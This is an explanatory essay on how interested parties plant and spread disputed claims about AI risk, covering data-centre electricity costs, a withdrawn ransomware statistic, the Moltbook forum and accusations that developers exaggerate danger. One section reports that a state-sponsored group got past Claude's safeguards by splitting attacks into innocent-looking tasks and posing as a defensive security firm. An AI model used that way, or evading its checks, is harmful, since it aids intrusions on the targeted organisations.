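# How Interested Parties Shape and Spread Disputed Technical Claims About AI Risk

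## What is disputed about AI risk, and who gains from the answer

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rests largely on technical claims, meaning factual statements about what AI systems can do, what harm they cause or how well a safeguard works. Informed people disagree about many of these claims. Many of those who publicise them are interested parties, who gain or lose money, power or policy influence depending on whether others believe the claims. Interested parties include governments, companies, advocacy groups and donors, and each accuses the others of distorting the debate.

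An argument about electricity shows most of the difficulties. AI models run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of power, and many Americans believe that the new demand is raising their household bills. *New Consumer Reports Study Shows Americans Don't Want To Pay* (Corbett, 2026) reports that half the respondents in a Consumer Reports survey called it unacceptable to pass data centres' costs on to residents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found the complaint in both parties. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who had just won the governorship of Virginia, had promised to make data centres pay their own way, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called them "massive electricity hogs".

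Industry bodies responded to the complaint that data centres raise electricity bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a brief for EPRI, a research group owned by utilities, concluded that data centres had modestly lowered average rates between 2015 and 2024. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid the consultancy E3 for a review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that accounts that probably originated in China had posed as Americans and posted the complaint about bills on X.

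People on every side mix up four questions: whether the claim is true, who is making it, why, and whether they hide who they are. For now, the answer to the first depends on which years and prices a researcher looks at. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports Cornell University findings for 2025 that suggest the opposite of EPRI's.

Identifying who made a claim can take more than checking the title page. E3 wrote its review, but the Data Center Coalition paid for it. In a covert campaign, the person who gave the order may be neither the writer nor the funder. Attribution, in the strict sense, means only identifying who ran a campaign.

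Motives are easier to guess, but they prove less. In the opinion piece *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities are trying to lock in higher rates by combining old sales figures with new cost estimates, when growing sales should bring rates down. A utility doing this could be content for its other customers to blame data centres, even though it would seem to have good reason to defend them.

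Concealment is a separate matter. E3 named its sponsor in the acknowledgements and said the sponsor had reviewed the text before publication. The operators of the Chinese accounts pretended to be Americans, but they also posted links to legitimate news stories. Exposing the accounts therefore does not help answer the question about bills.

### Four kinds of claim

Technical claims about AI risk mostly fall into four kinds, and different evidence would settle each.

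- A capability claim is about what a system can do, for instance that a model can break into a company's network without a human directing it. A controlled test could settle that, provided the tester has access to the model.
- A harm claim is about what happens to people, for instance that AI-made videos mislead voters. In October 2026 one fake video about a US Senate candidate drew roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to figures from the company Alethea in KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Views do not show that anyone believed it, so the claim needs evidence about the viewers.
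- A safeguard claim is about how well a protection works. OpenAI stated that its models had refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Outsiders can try similar requests, but only the company has the logs.
- A claim about cost to others concerns a burden on people who did not choose it, such as the electricity bills. Much of this is accounting: customers share a grid, and someone has to decide how to divide the cost of enlarging it.

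These claims are easy to contest, partly because much of the data is private. In October 2026 X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts over suspected Chinese, Russian and Iranian influence operations. Yang points out in *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* that the company published no detailed evidence and no breakdown by country. Readers therefore have little besides X's word for judging the claim.

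Independent tests are also scarce. Beer and colleagues drew on only 11 studies of electricity rates and warned that many existing studies show correlation, not causation. Outside funding is common even in this small literature. Latitude Media notes that Google supported another report on the subject, from Columbia University.

Results can also go out of date quickly. EPRI published findings in June 2026 using data that end in 2024. Residential electricity rates had roughly tracked inflation until then, but according to Latitude Media they rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Such a finding can be correct for its period and still mislead anyone who quotes it as current. The problem is worse for tests of AI models, because a developer may replace the model within months.

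Leaving out context can also mislead people about how data centres affect electricity bills. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid for 13 US states and Washington, D.C., estimated that data centre demand had contributed $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions for future power supply. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* includes the figure with a warning that it is not a direct addition to homeowners' bills. Without saying anything false, someone could alarm people by omitting that warning or reassure them by discussing only past retail rates.

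### Who stands to gain

The interests are less tidy than the accusations suggest, because several of the parties can gain from alarm and from reassurance.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, are the clearest case. Talk of danger can make their products look powerful and lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but it can also lead to limits on what the developers sell and where they build. Their money supported both sides of the debate over regulation in the 2026 US midterm elections. Public First, a political funding group backed by the developer Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,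 spent at least $54 million in favour of light federal rules. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money, which makes it hard to classify either one simply as "industry" or "critics of industry".

These companies also have money at stake in the electricity claim. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades their data centres need, as Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

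Investors want projects to go ahead and company valuations to hold. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that local protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had none. Richards (2026) recounts the episode in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

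Chip makers have the simplest interest, since nearly every new data centre buys their chips. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the think tank FDD, opens with a line about AI from Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia: "Every nation will build it." Nvidia loses money if fear of AI leads governments to restrict chip exports or local authorities to refuse building permits, but it may gain if countries fear falling behind a rival.

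Security vendors sell protection against the threats they describe. Alethea, the threat-intelligence company behind the figure of 857,000 views, published an analysis of foreign posts about data centres. The analysis warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" if the activity went unchecked, but Alethea then told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact in the analysis. This doesn't make its counts wrong, but it gives readers reason to judge them separately from the warnings.

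Governments can cite AI's dangers to justify controls at home and restrictions on other countries, or play them down to protect an industry they want to grow. A foreign government may gain if a competitor builds more slowly. Elected politicians are more immediately concerned with winning households' votes.

Advocacy groups need members, money and laws, and a group that exists to warn about a danger will find it awkward to announce that the danger has shrunk. Groups that campaign against regulation will find it awkward to admit that the danger has grown. Donors on either side may be sincere and still have a stake in the outcome. Amodei, for example, gives money to promote rules that would bind his own company.

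Researchers depend on grants and publication, and often on access that only a company can give. Media organisations need readers, and a secret foreign campaign makes a more exciting headline than a hearing on electricity tariffs.

### Words for how claims travel

Seeding means introducing a claim, either for the first time or to a new audience, so that others will repeat it. Amplification is anything that makes an existing claim reach more people or appear more widely held. The fake video about the Senate candidate was both seeded and amplified. An X account created the month before, with few followers, posted it. Fifteen accounts that the researcher Darren Linvill flagged as bots shared the post immediately, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings brought it to a much bigger audience, according to KPBS.

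An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes, usually while hiding who runs it. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) counts an effort as an influence operation only if it relies at least partly on covert activity. His definition therefore excludes openly signed lobbying campaigns, even misleading ones.

Covert campaigns on social media depend on inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them. A person or software may operate such an account. In August 2026, X reported 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts of this kind, about 200 of which were posting on US AI and energy policy, according to Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

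Disinformation is false content that people spread knowing it is false. Misinformation is false content that people spread believing it is true. Malinformation is true content that people spread with intent to harm, often out of context. All three definitions depend on what the spreader believes or intends, which outsiders seldom know, and the definition of malinformation is also less settled. Richards observes that some writers also require malinformation to involve exaggeration, manipulation or missing context, and that a foreign account reposting an accurate American news story may not meet that test.

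Selective sharing means publicising only the genuine findings that favour one side. Companies and campaigners can do it under their own names, and it probably accounts for a good deal of what the public hears about AI risk.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, then at the social media analysis company Graphika, argued that investigators cannot measure how an influence operation changes opinion while it is running, but can estimate how much it matters by tracking where its content goes. They look for the insertion point, where the operators first planted the message, and for breakout moments, when the message spreads on its own into a new community. Nimmo uses this evidence to sort operations into six categories.

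1. The operation stays on one platform and in one community. In 2017 a network on Twitter sent 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing Polish protesters of being fake, and the traffic fell to zero within a couple of hours.
2. The operation breaks out on a single platform, or plants content on several platforms without breaking out on any. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the reactions came from its own members.
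3. The message breaks out on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream media. The conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon passed through this stage. It rarely lasts, because reporters notice.
4. Mainstream media carry the message. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that an Iranian operation had put on a fake website.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it. In 2016 Donald Trump told a rally that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, a theory that the Russian state outlet Sputnik had promoted two weeks earlier.
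6. The operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and the leaks led its chair to resign. The emails were genuine.

A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later fall. It also measures spread rather than persuasion. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in May 2016 by organising two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraging people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people turned up on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt.

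The scale has other limits. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises the problem of operations that do not seek a mass audience. The scale is also hard to apply to claims that were already popular. American newspapers were already reporting on data centres and electricity bills, so an investigator learns nothing about a covert campaign from seeing that claim in the news and has to trace the campaign's own posts instead. OpenAI, which now employs Nimmo, put one of the two Chinese campaigns it exposed in June 2026 in Category One, and Nimmo said of the argument over data centres that "The debate existed already", as The Next Web (2026) reported.

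### The five accusations

Five accusations recur in the dispute over who is distorting the public's view of AI risk:

- AI developers exaggerate the danger of their own products, to make them look powerful and to win rules that shut out competitors.
- The AI industry manufactures doubt about real harms, and fear of China, to escape regulation.
- A network of wealthy donors manufactures alarm by paying for the research, advocacy and journalism that spread it.
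- Foreign states covertly inflame the American debate in order to slow down American AI.
- Governments use claims about AI risk as a weapon against rival countries and their companies.

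## How a claim is planted and spread

In all five accusations, somebody takes a claim from a document that few people read and brings it to people who can act on it. The claim usually starts in a preprint (a paper posted before other researchers have reviewed it), a company report or a witness's testimony. A university, a legislature or another trusted host lends its name to the document, journalists cover it, and later writers cite the coverage. An official may eventually use the claim to justify a budget or a law. The claim can change a great deal along the way without anybody lying, because each writer shortens the previous account and tends to cut the qualifications first.

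### A ransomware figure, step by step

A claim about ransomware, the software criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays, followed most of this route in 2025. That April, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". MIT Sloan withdrew it some months later, after security researchers ridiculed it.

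Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". They labelled eight criminal groups AI-enabled, from LockBit with 815 attacks down to FunkSec with 74, and counted every attack by those groups. They gave no evidence that AI had played a part in each attack, or even in most of them.

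The evidence for the labels was also weak. For four of the eight groups, including LockBit, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, pointed out that none of these advisories mention AI. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose headline warns that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a forecast for the year after the attacks being counted. The source cited for FunkSec does describe a group using AI, but FunkSec accounts for under 3% of the total.

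The total itself looks wrong. Another table in the paper gives yearly counts for ten "AI associated" groups, and their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. So the "recorded ransomware events" seem to be the work of just those ten groups, and the 80.83% seems to be the share carried out by eight of them, leaving out Play and Medusa. Because the paper labels all ten as AI associated, its own method should have produced 100%. For comparison, the security company Securin (2026) studied 7,061 confirmed victims of 117 groups for its report on 2025.

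People who read only the summary saw a much simpler claim: "In 2023 – 2024, AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." So the first qualification was lost before anyone else repeated the figure. At this stage, only the authors or a reviewer they chose to ask could have restored it, and working papers don't require review. Safe Security also had something to gain. As Gooding notes, it sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper ends by urging organisations to embrace AI to manage that risk.

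The trusted host was MIT. Its cybersecurity programme is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers, and Gooding argues that readers took the MIT name as a sign of peer review. Readers who make that assumption treat a paper the university has published as one it has checked. A claim is probably easiest to stop at the host, since there is only one host. MIT Sloan did eventually act, but only after the figure had been public for about six months. Church's article for MIT Sloan's website, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still quotes Siegel on the threat, beneath an editor's note saying that all references to the paper have been removed.

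Journalists then left out the method. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote in September that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and added, "This statistic isn't theoretical". He also described criminals deploying systems that could run a whole campaign on their own. TechRadar inverted the figure in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, although nobody had shown that the remaining attacks were free of AI. Both outlets named Safe Security as a partner in the research, but neither indicated that the number described groups rather than attacks, which a reporter could have learned in a few minutes by reading as far as the table.

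Citation makes one source look like several. Rosenquist (2025) wrote about the paper on his blog, and the trade site Security Boulevard syndicated the post under a headline about AI being used in 80% of ransomware attacks. Anyone searching for the figure that autumn would have found a university, a conference organiser's news site, a technology magazine and a security blog that seemed to agree, but all four relied on the same table. Rosenquist did link to the paper, which gave readers a way to catch the mistake.

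Specialists finally caught the error. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that some of the groups had been operating before generative AI took off, and that CISA had never reported the criminals known as REvil using AI to set ransoms. The paper also listed Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. Siegel replied, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. Hardly anyone had disputed the increase, but that is a much weaker claim than 80.83%. It is also odd to call for a way to measure AI use after publishing a measurement to two decimal places.

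Accounts of the withdrawal name news outlets that repeated the figure, but no government that acted on it. Claims about cybercrime sometimes reach legislators directly. In April 2026, Kaiser, an executive at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon and a former FBI official, testified to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives (Kaiser 2026, *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*). Such a witness doesn't need a journalist to reach legislators, so the committee's staff and the other witnesses are best placed to ask for the data. By the time a claim gets into policy, officials often have a number without the document behind it, and a later withdrawal of the document doesn't automatically change a budget that relied on the number.

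### The figure comes back

A very similar number appeared in 2026. The security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them reported that attackers had used AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported this as "more than eight out of 10 attacks". But the 84% is a share of victims, and about 69% of them had suffered several successful attacks in the previous year. A victim who saw AI in just one of those attacks would count towards the 84%. Victims may also be guessing, since they can't tell from a well-written phishing email whether AI wrote it. The article's expert was Chris Inglis, a former White House cyber director who sits on Semperis's board.

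Other companies' findings depend heavily on what they asked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* reports that 65% of victims in a Proofpoint survey believed AI had made the attack more effective, mostly by producing more convincing emails. Securin looked at campaigns instead of opinions and found that only a small number had relied on AI in ways critical to carrying them out. In March 2026, IBM researchers judged a piece of AI-written malware from a real ransomware attack "mediocre", though they expected the mediocrity to be temporary, according to IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026). All four companies sell security products, so a vendor's commercial interest doesn't by itself determine what it reports.

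Beaumont wrote in October 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but in September 2026 criminals used AI in an attack on British schools. The security company Bitdefender concluded that a human chose the objectives and an AI agent ran the commands. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* describes the evidence: the attacker retried a failed command after 41 seconds, altered it 49 seconds later, and completely rewrote it 47 seconds after that, faster than anyone could have typed it. Bitdefender called it the "first case of this kind" and expects more in 2027. The attack doesn't support the 80% figure, which was about 2023 and 2024, but people who concluded from the withdrawal that AI ransomware was a myth now hold an outdated belief too.

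### Moltbook

A claim can spread in far fewer steps when it starts as a screenshot. On 28 January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened only for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and invented a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was almost as impressed, though Fortune (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that many posts might be fake or flawed.

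The screenshots implied that agents left to themselves are capable of developing beliefs and hostility of their own. Readers couldn't assess that claim without knowing who was posting, which the screenshots didn't show. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects what investigators found. The security company Wiz discovered that about 17,000 human accounts ran the supposed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Moltbook could have intervened most easily, by verifying accounts and limiting how many one person could register.

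Some of the people involved had things to sell. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about advanced AI, looked into the most widely shared posts. He told The Verge, in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that two posts about how AIs might communicate in secret came from agents linked to people marketing AI messaging apps. Li also mentions a cryptocurrency that rose by 1,800% on the excitement. Stewart's finding is more persuasive because his employer might have been expected to welcome frightening posts. He added that scheming by AI systems remains a real concern.

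Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting autonomously from those prompted by people. The software behind the agents wakes each one at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person who prompts an agent by hand disrupts that pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. He classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

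None of the six viral themes Li studied began with a clearly autonomous account. He linked four to human involvement, found that the platform's design had encouraged one, and could not determine the origin of the last. He was able to check his analysis when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were supervising them.

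The evidence is still indirect. Li also scored posts for signs of human prompting, such as promotional language, and the scores were not significantly associated with the timing. He concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of human involvement, though a sceptic could equally conclude that the second measure failed to confirm the first. Stewart was more cautious, describing to Fortune (2026) a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a person had chosen.

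An outdated version of the correction also spread. The entertainment site Complex quoted an early version of Li's preprint, in which three of the six themes traced to irregular accounts and two had too little posting history to classify. In Li's later version, four of the six traced to irregular accounts. People who read only the Complex article have no reason to know that the numbers changed.

### Methods of amplification

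Interested parties have several ways to push a claim further along the route. Some cost money and some cost nothing.

The most direct method is to pay creators who already have an audience on video or social media platforms. A sponsor supplies the message and the creator presents it as a personal view. Viewers who trust the creator have little reason to ask where the message came from, and without a disclosure they don't know to ask who paid. Critics accuse the AI industry of using this method to spread fear of China. Platforms and regulators can demand disclosure, but they first have to find out about the payment, so often only the creator can stop the arrangement.

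Networks of fake accounts create an appearance of agreement. On Moltbook, Li found four accounts that had produced 32% of all comments, in bursts coordinated to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, which suggests that platforms can curb such networks once they look for them. It's less clear how much influence such networks have on their own. The fake video about a US Senate candidate, for instance, needed more than bots to reach a large audience.

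Content farms publish large numbers of cheap articles, and their operators can copy one claim onto many sites. Search engines, and chatbots that draw on the web, can then find what appear to be many independent sources. AI has made the articles even cheaper to produce. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Anthropic's model Claude to mass-produce them, but adds that it remains uncertain whether such campaigns influence opinion. Honest syndication can also make one source look like several, as happened with the ransomware figure.

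Recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, can spread a claim without any propagandist. Many rank posts by how likely people are to react, which favours a startling claim over its qualifications. A campaign can exploit this by buying or faking the first few hundred reactions. Such ranking also concentrates votes on a few posts, and Moltbook was an extreme case. Li cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 posts in which votes had a Gini coefficient of 0.979, where 1 would mean that a single post received every vote. Outsiders who judged the agents by the most popular posts were therefore looking at a tiny and very unusual sample. Only the platform can change the ranking, but users can look at ordinary posts before drawing a conclusion.

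Rebuttals also spread claims. Gooding describes how Beaumont dismissed a magazine article about AI ransomware in a LinkedIn post that linked to it and drew more than 400 responses. Many of those readers had presumably not seen the article before. Critics can reduce the damage by starting with the correct information, leaving out the link, and ignoring claims that have reached nobody. But silence can also do harm, since MIT Sloan might never have withdrawn the ransomware paper without the loud criticism it received.

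### How honest studies can mislead

The ransomware figure depended on bad labelling, and Moltbook's popularity depended on posts that were not what they seemed. A propagandist can mislead people without either, by sharing only the studies that support their position. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, promoting independent studies that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to test whether such selective sharing could work even if every study was sound.

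The model works in rounds:

1. Scientists choose between two actions, which could stand for an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that action A succeeds 50% of the time. Action B succeeds either slightly more often or slightly less often than that, and the scientists don't know which. In fact B is better.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think it more likely than not test B a set number of times, while the others stay with A and learn nothing new about B.
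3. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B, with a belief somewhere between 0 and 50%, and listen to some of the scientists.
5. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to every policy maker only those in which B did badly.

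Weatherall and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings. In many combinations, the scientists correctly agreed that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody had falsified or suppressed any results.

Suppose, for example, that B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse, and that it really is better. Twenty research teams each test it ten times. Each team has a 0.166 probability of seeing four or fewer successes by bad luck, so about three of the 20 studies will wrongly suggest that B is worse.

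A reader who starts out 50% confident that B is better has odds of 1 to 1. A study with *s* successes in ten trials multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each success and divides them by 1.5 for each failure, so in total it multiplies them by 1.5^(2*s*−10). A result of 4 out of 10 therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5^(−2), or about 0.44. If a propagandist shares three such results and the reader sees nothing else, the odds fall to 1.5^(−6), or about 0.088 to 1, which is a belief of about 8%. A reader who starts at 25%, the average for the model's sceptical policy makers, falls to about 3%.

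All 20 studies together support the opposite conclusion. The average result is 6 out of 10, which multiplies the odds that B is better by 2.25. Twenty studies at that average multiply the odds by 1.5^40, to about 11 million to one. The reader has done the arithmetic correctly both times, and the three studies are as genuine as the other 17. The reader's mistake is treating the three as a random sample when they were selected.

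Three average studies from elsewhere are enough to cancel the three bad ones, and six would bring the reader to about 92%. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policy makers who listened to more scientists were likewise harder to fool. But a reader who sees one 4-out-of-10 result in three places and mistakes it for three studies ends up at the same 8%. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without this double counting, the propagandist was less effective but could still succeed.

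Larger studies are a stronger protection, because luck evens out over more trials:

| | 10 trials per study | 100 trials per study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a study points the wrong way | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Misleading studies expected among 20 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one of the 20 misleads | 97% | 29% |
| Effect of an average study on the odds | × 2.25 | × about 3,300 |

Much of the gain remains even without more data. If two teams ran 100 trials each, they would match the 200 trials in the 20 small studies, but there would be only a 3% chance that either team produced anything a propagandist could use. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists pool small ones before publishing.

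The same reasoning applies in reverse to a company that pays for its own research and publishes only the results it likes, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. Such a company does best by splitting its budget into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials of an action that succeeds 60% of the time, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 400 failures. Selective sharing can still be the better strategy, because other people pay for the studies and critics can't dismiss them as industry science. Adding more scientists can even help the propagandist if policy makers keep listening to the same number of them, because there are then more misleading studies to choose from.

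A journalist trying to be fair can have a milder version of this effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who passes on one result for each side every round. Policy makers still tended towards the truth, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. In the example above, two random studies typically multiply the odds by about five, compared with about one and a half for a balanced pair.

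The model differs from the dispute over AI risk in two ways that limit how directly it applies. First, its policy makers take every result at face value, without asking why someone sent it to them. Real audiences can discount a source they distrust, although O'Connor and Weatherall showed in earlier work that some sensible-looking ways of doing so leave people permanently divided. Second, the model has a single propagandist pushing in one direction. In the argument over AI, rival groups circulate opposite selections of results, and the model can't predict the effect of that. Weatherall and colleagues also accept that a simulation can't prove that this strategy delayed action on smoking, and argue only that it strengthens the historical evidence.

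Another assumption in the model is that studies go wrong only by chance, which is why more trials help so much. A larger sample doesn't correct a study that measures the wrong thing. Siegel and colleagues had 2,811 attacks, and labelling another 10,000 the same way would have made the figure look more solid but no more accurate.

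## The case that AI developers exaggerate the danger

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of three rival companies of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) identifies them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun believed they wanted regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to favor companies already in it.

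Two years later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Donald Trump on AI, made the same accusation from the White House. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of inflated claims about AI, is more suspicious of the publicity. He wrote "I feel that we were played" when Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release.

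Critics argue that a company that calls its own model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and that few people can check the claim if the company withholds the model. In their account, investors conclude that the company is ahead of its rivals, and legislators conclude that they need rules and ask the company to help write them. Those rules then favour the company over start-ups that can't afford the lawyers and testing teams needed to comply. Their argument doesn't require anyone to lie, since the company is happy to publicise a frightening estimate from an employee who sincerely believes it.

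Critics often run together three versions of the accusation, which need different evidence:

- **Marketing.** Alarming claims advertise the product and attract investors. To test this, compare the claims with what the models turn out to do.
- **Regulatory capture.** Alarm produces rules that only large firms can meet. This could be true even if every warning were accurate, so the evidence to look at is the rules.
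- **Distraction.** Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. This depends on whether people who worry about one danger worry less about another.

In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that "some of the things just can be verified now" and that others depend on the future. His forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years can't be verified yet. Three other warnings from developers are specific enough to check.

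### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any piece of text, but published only a much smaller version and withheld the full one. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. Many news reports reduced this to the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work.

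In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of GPT-2, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. No disaster followed its release of the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 itself looks overblown. The kinds of misuse it listed did arrive, but several years later, with models that wrote better and cost less to use. The former Sputnik Moldova editor who mass-produced articles with Claude did much what OpenAI had feared in 2019.

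The commercial timing fits the critics' argument. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, the month after it announced GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But the sequence doesn't show that the warning brought in the money. OpenAI had no product on sale in February, and the text GPT-2 produced could also have impressed investors.

### The espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002) had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making only a handful of important decisions in each campaign. It called this the first documented large-scale AI cyberattack "executed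 without substantial human intervention" (quoted in Rogelberg 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

The US senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm and called for regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", and said that such "dubious studies" were meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He meant models that anyone can download and run, which were Meta's speciality at the time.

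Security researchers had a narrower objection, because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files that the attackers used. Reports of this kind normally include them so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruders. The critics included Kevin Beaumont, who had ridiculed the paper behind the 80% ransomware figure.

Dan Goodin reported similar doubts in Ars Technica. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is especially hard to check. An automated tool can send thousands of requests while a person spends a minute choosing the target, so the AI's share depends heavily on whether you count requests, hours or decisions. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first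 described thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second.

The report was in some ways an odd advertisement for Anthropic. It described criminals misusing the company's product, and said that few of the intrusions had succeeded and that Claude had sometimes invented results. But it helped the case against downloadable models, because Anthropic could monitor and ban its users, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do.

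Anthropic has since repeated the core of the story to investors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company's stock market filing describes roughly 30 targets and a limited number of successful intrusions. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic is less likely to have invented the incident. Bitdefender found a similar division of labour in the 2026 attack on British schools, which also makes Anthropic's account more believable, but neither the filing nor Bitdefender's finding confirms the 80 to 90% figure.

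### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that the demonstration had been run without sandboxing, a protection that confines a program to part of a computer. He added that downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

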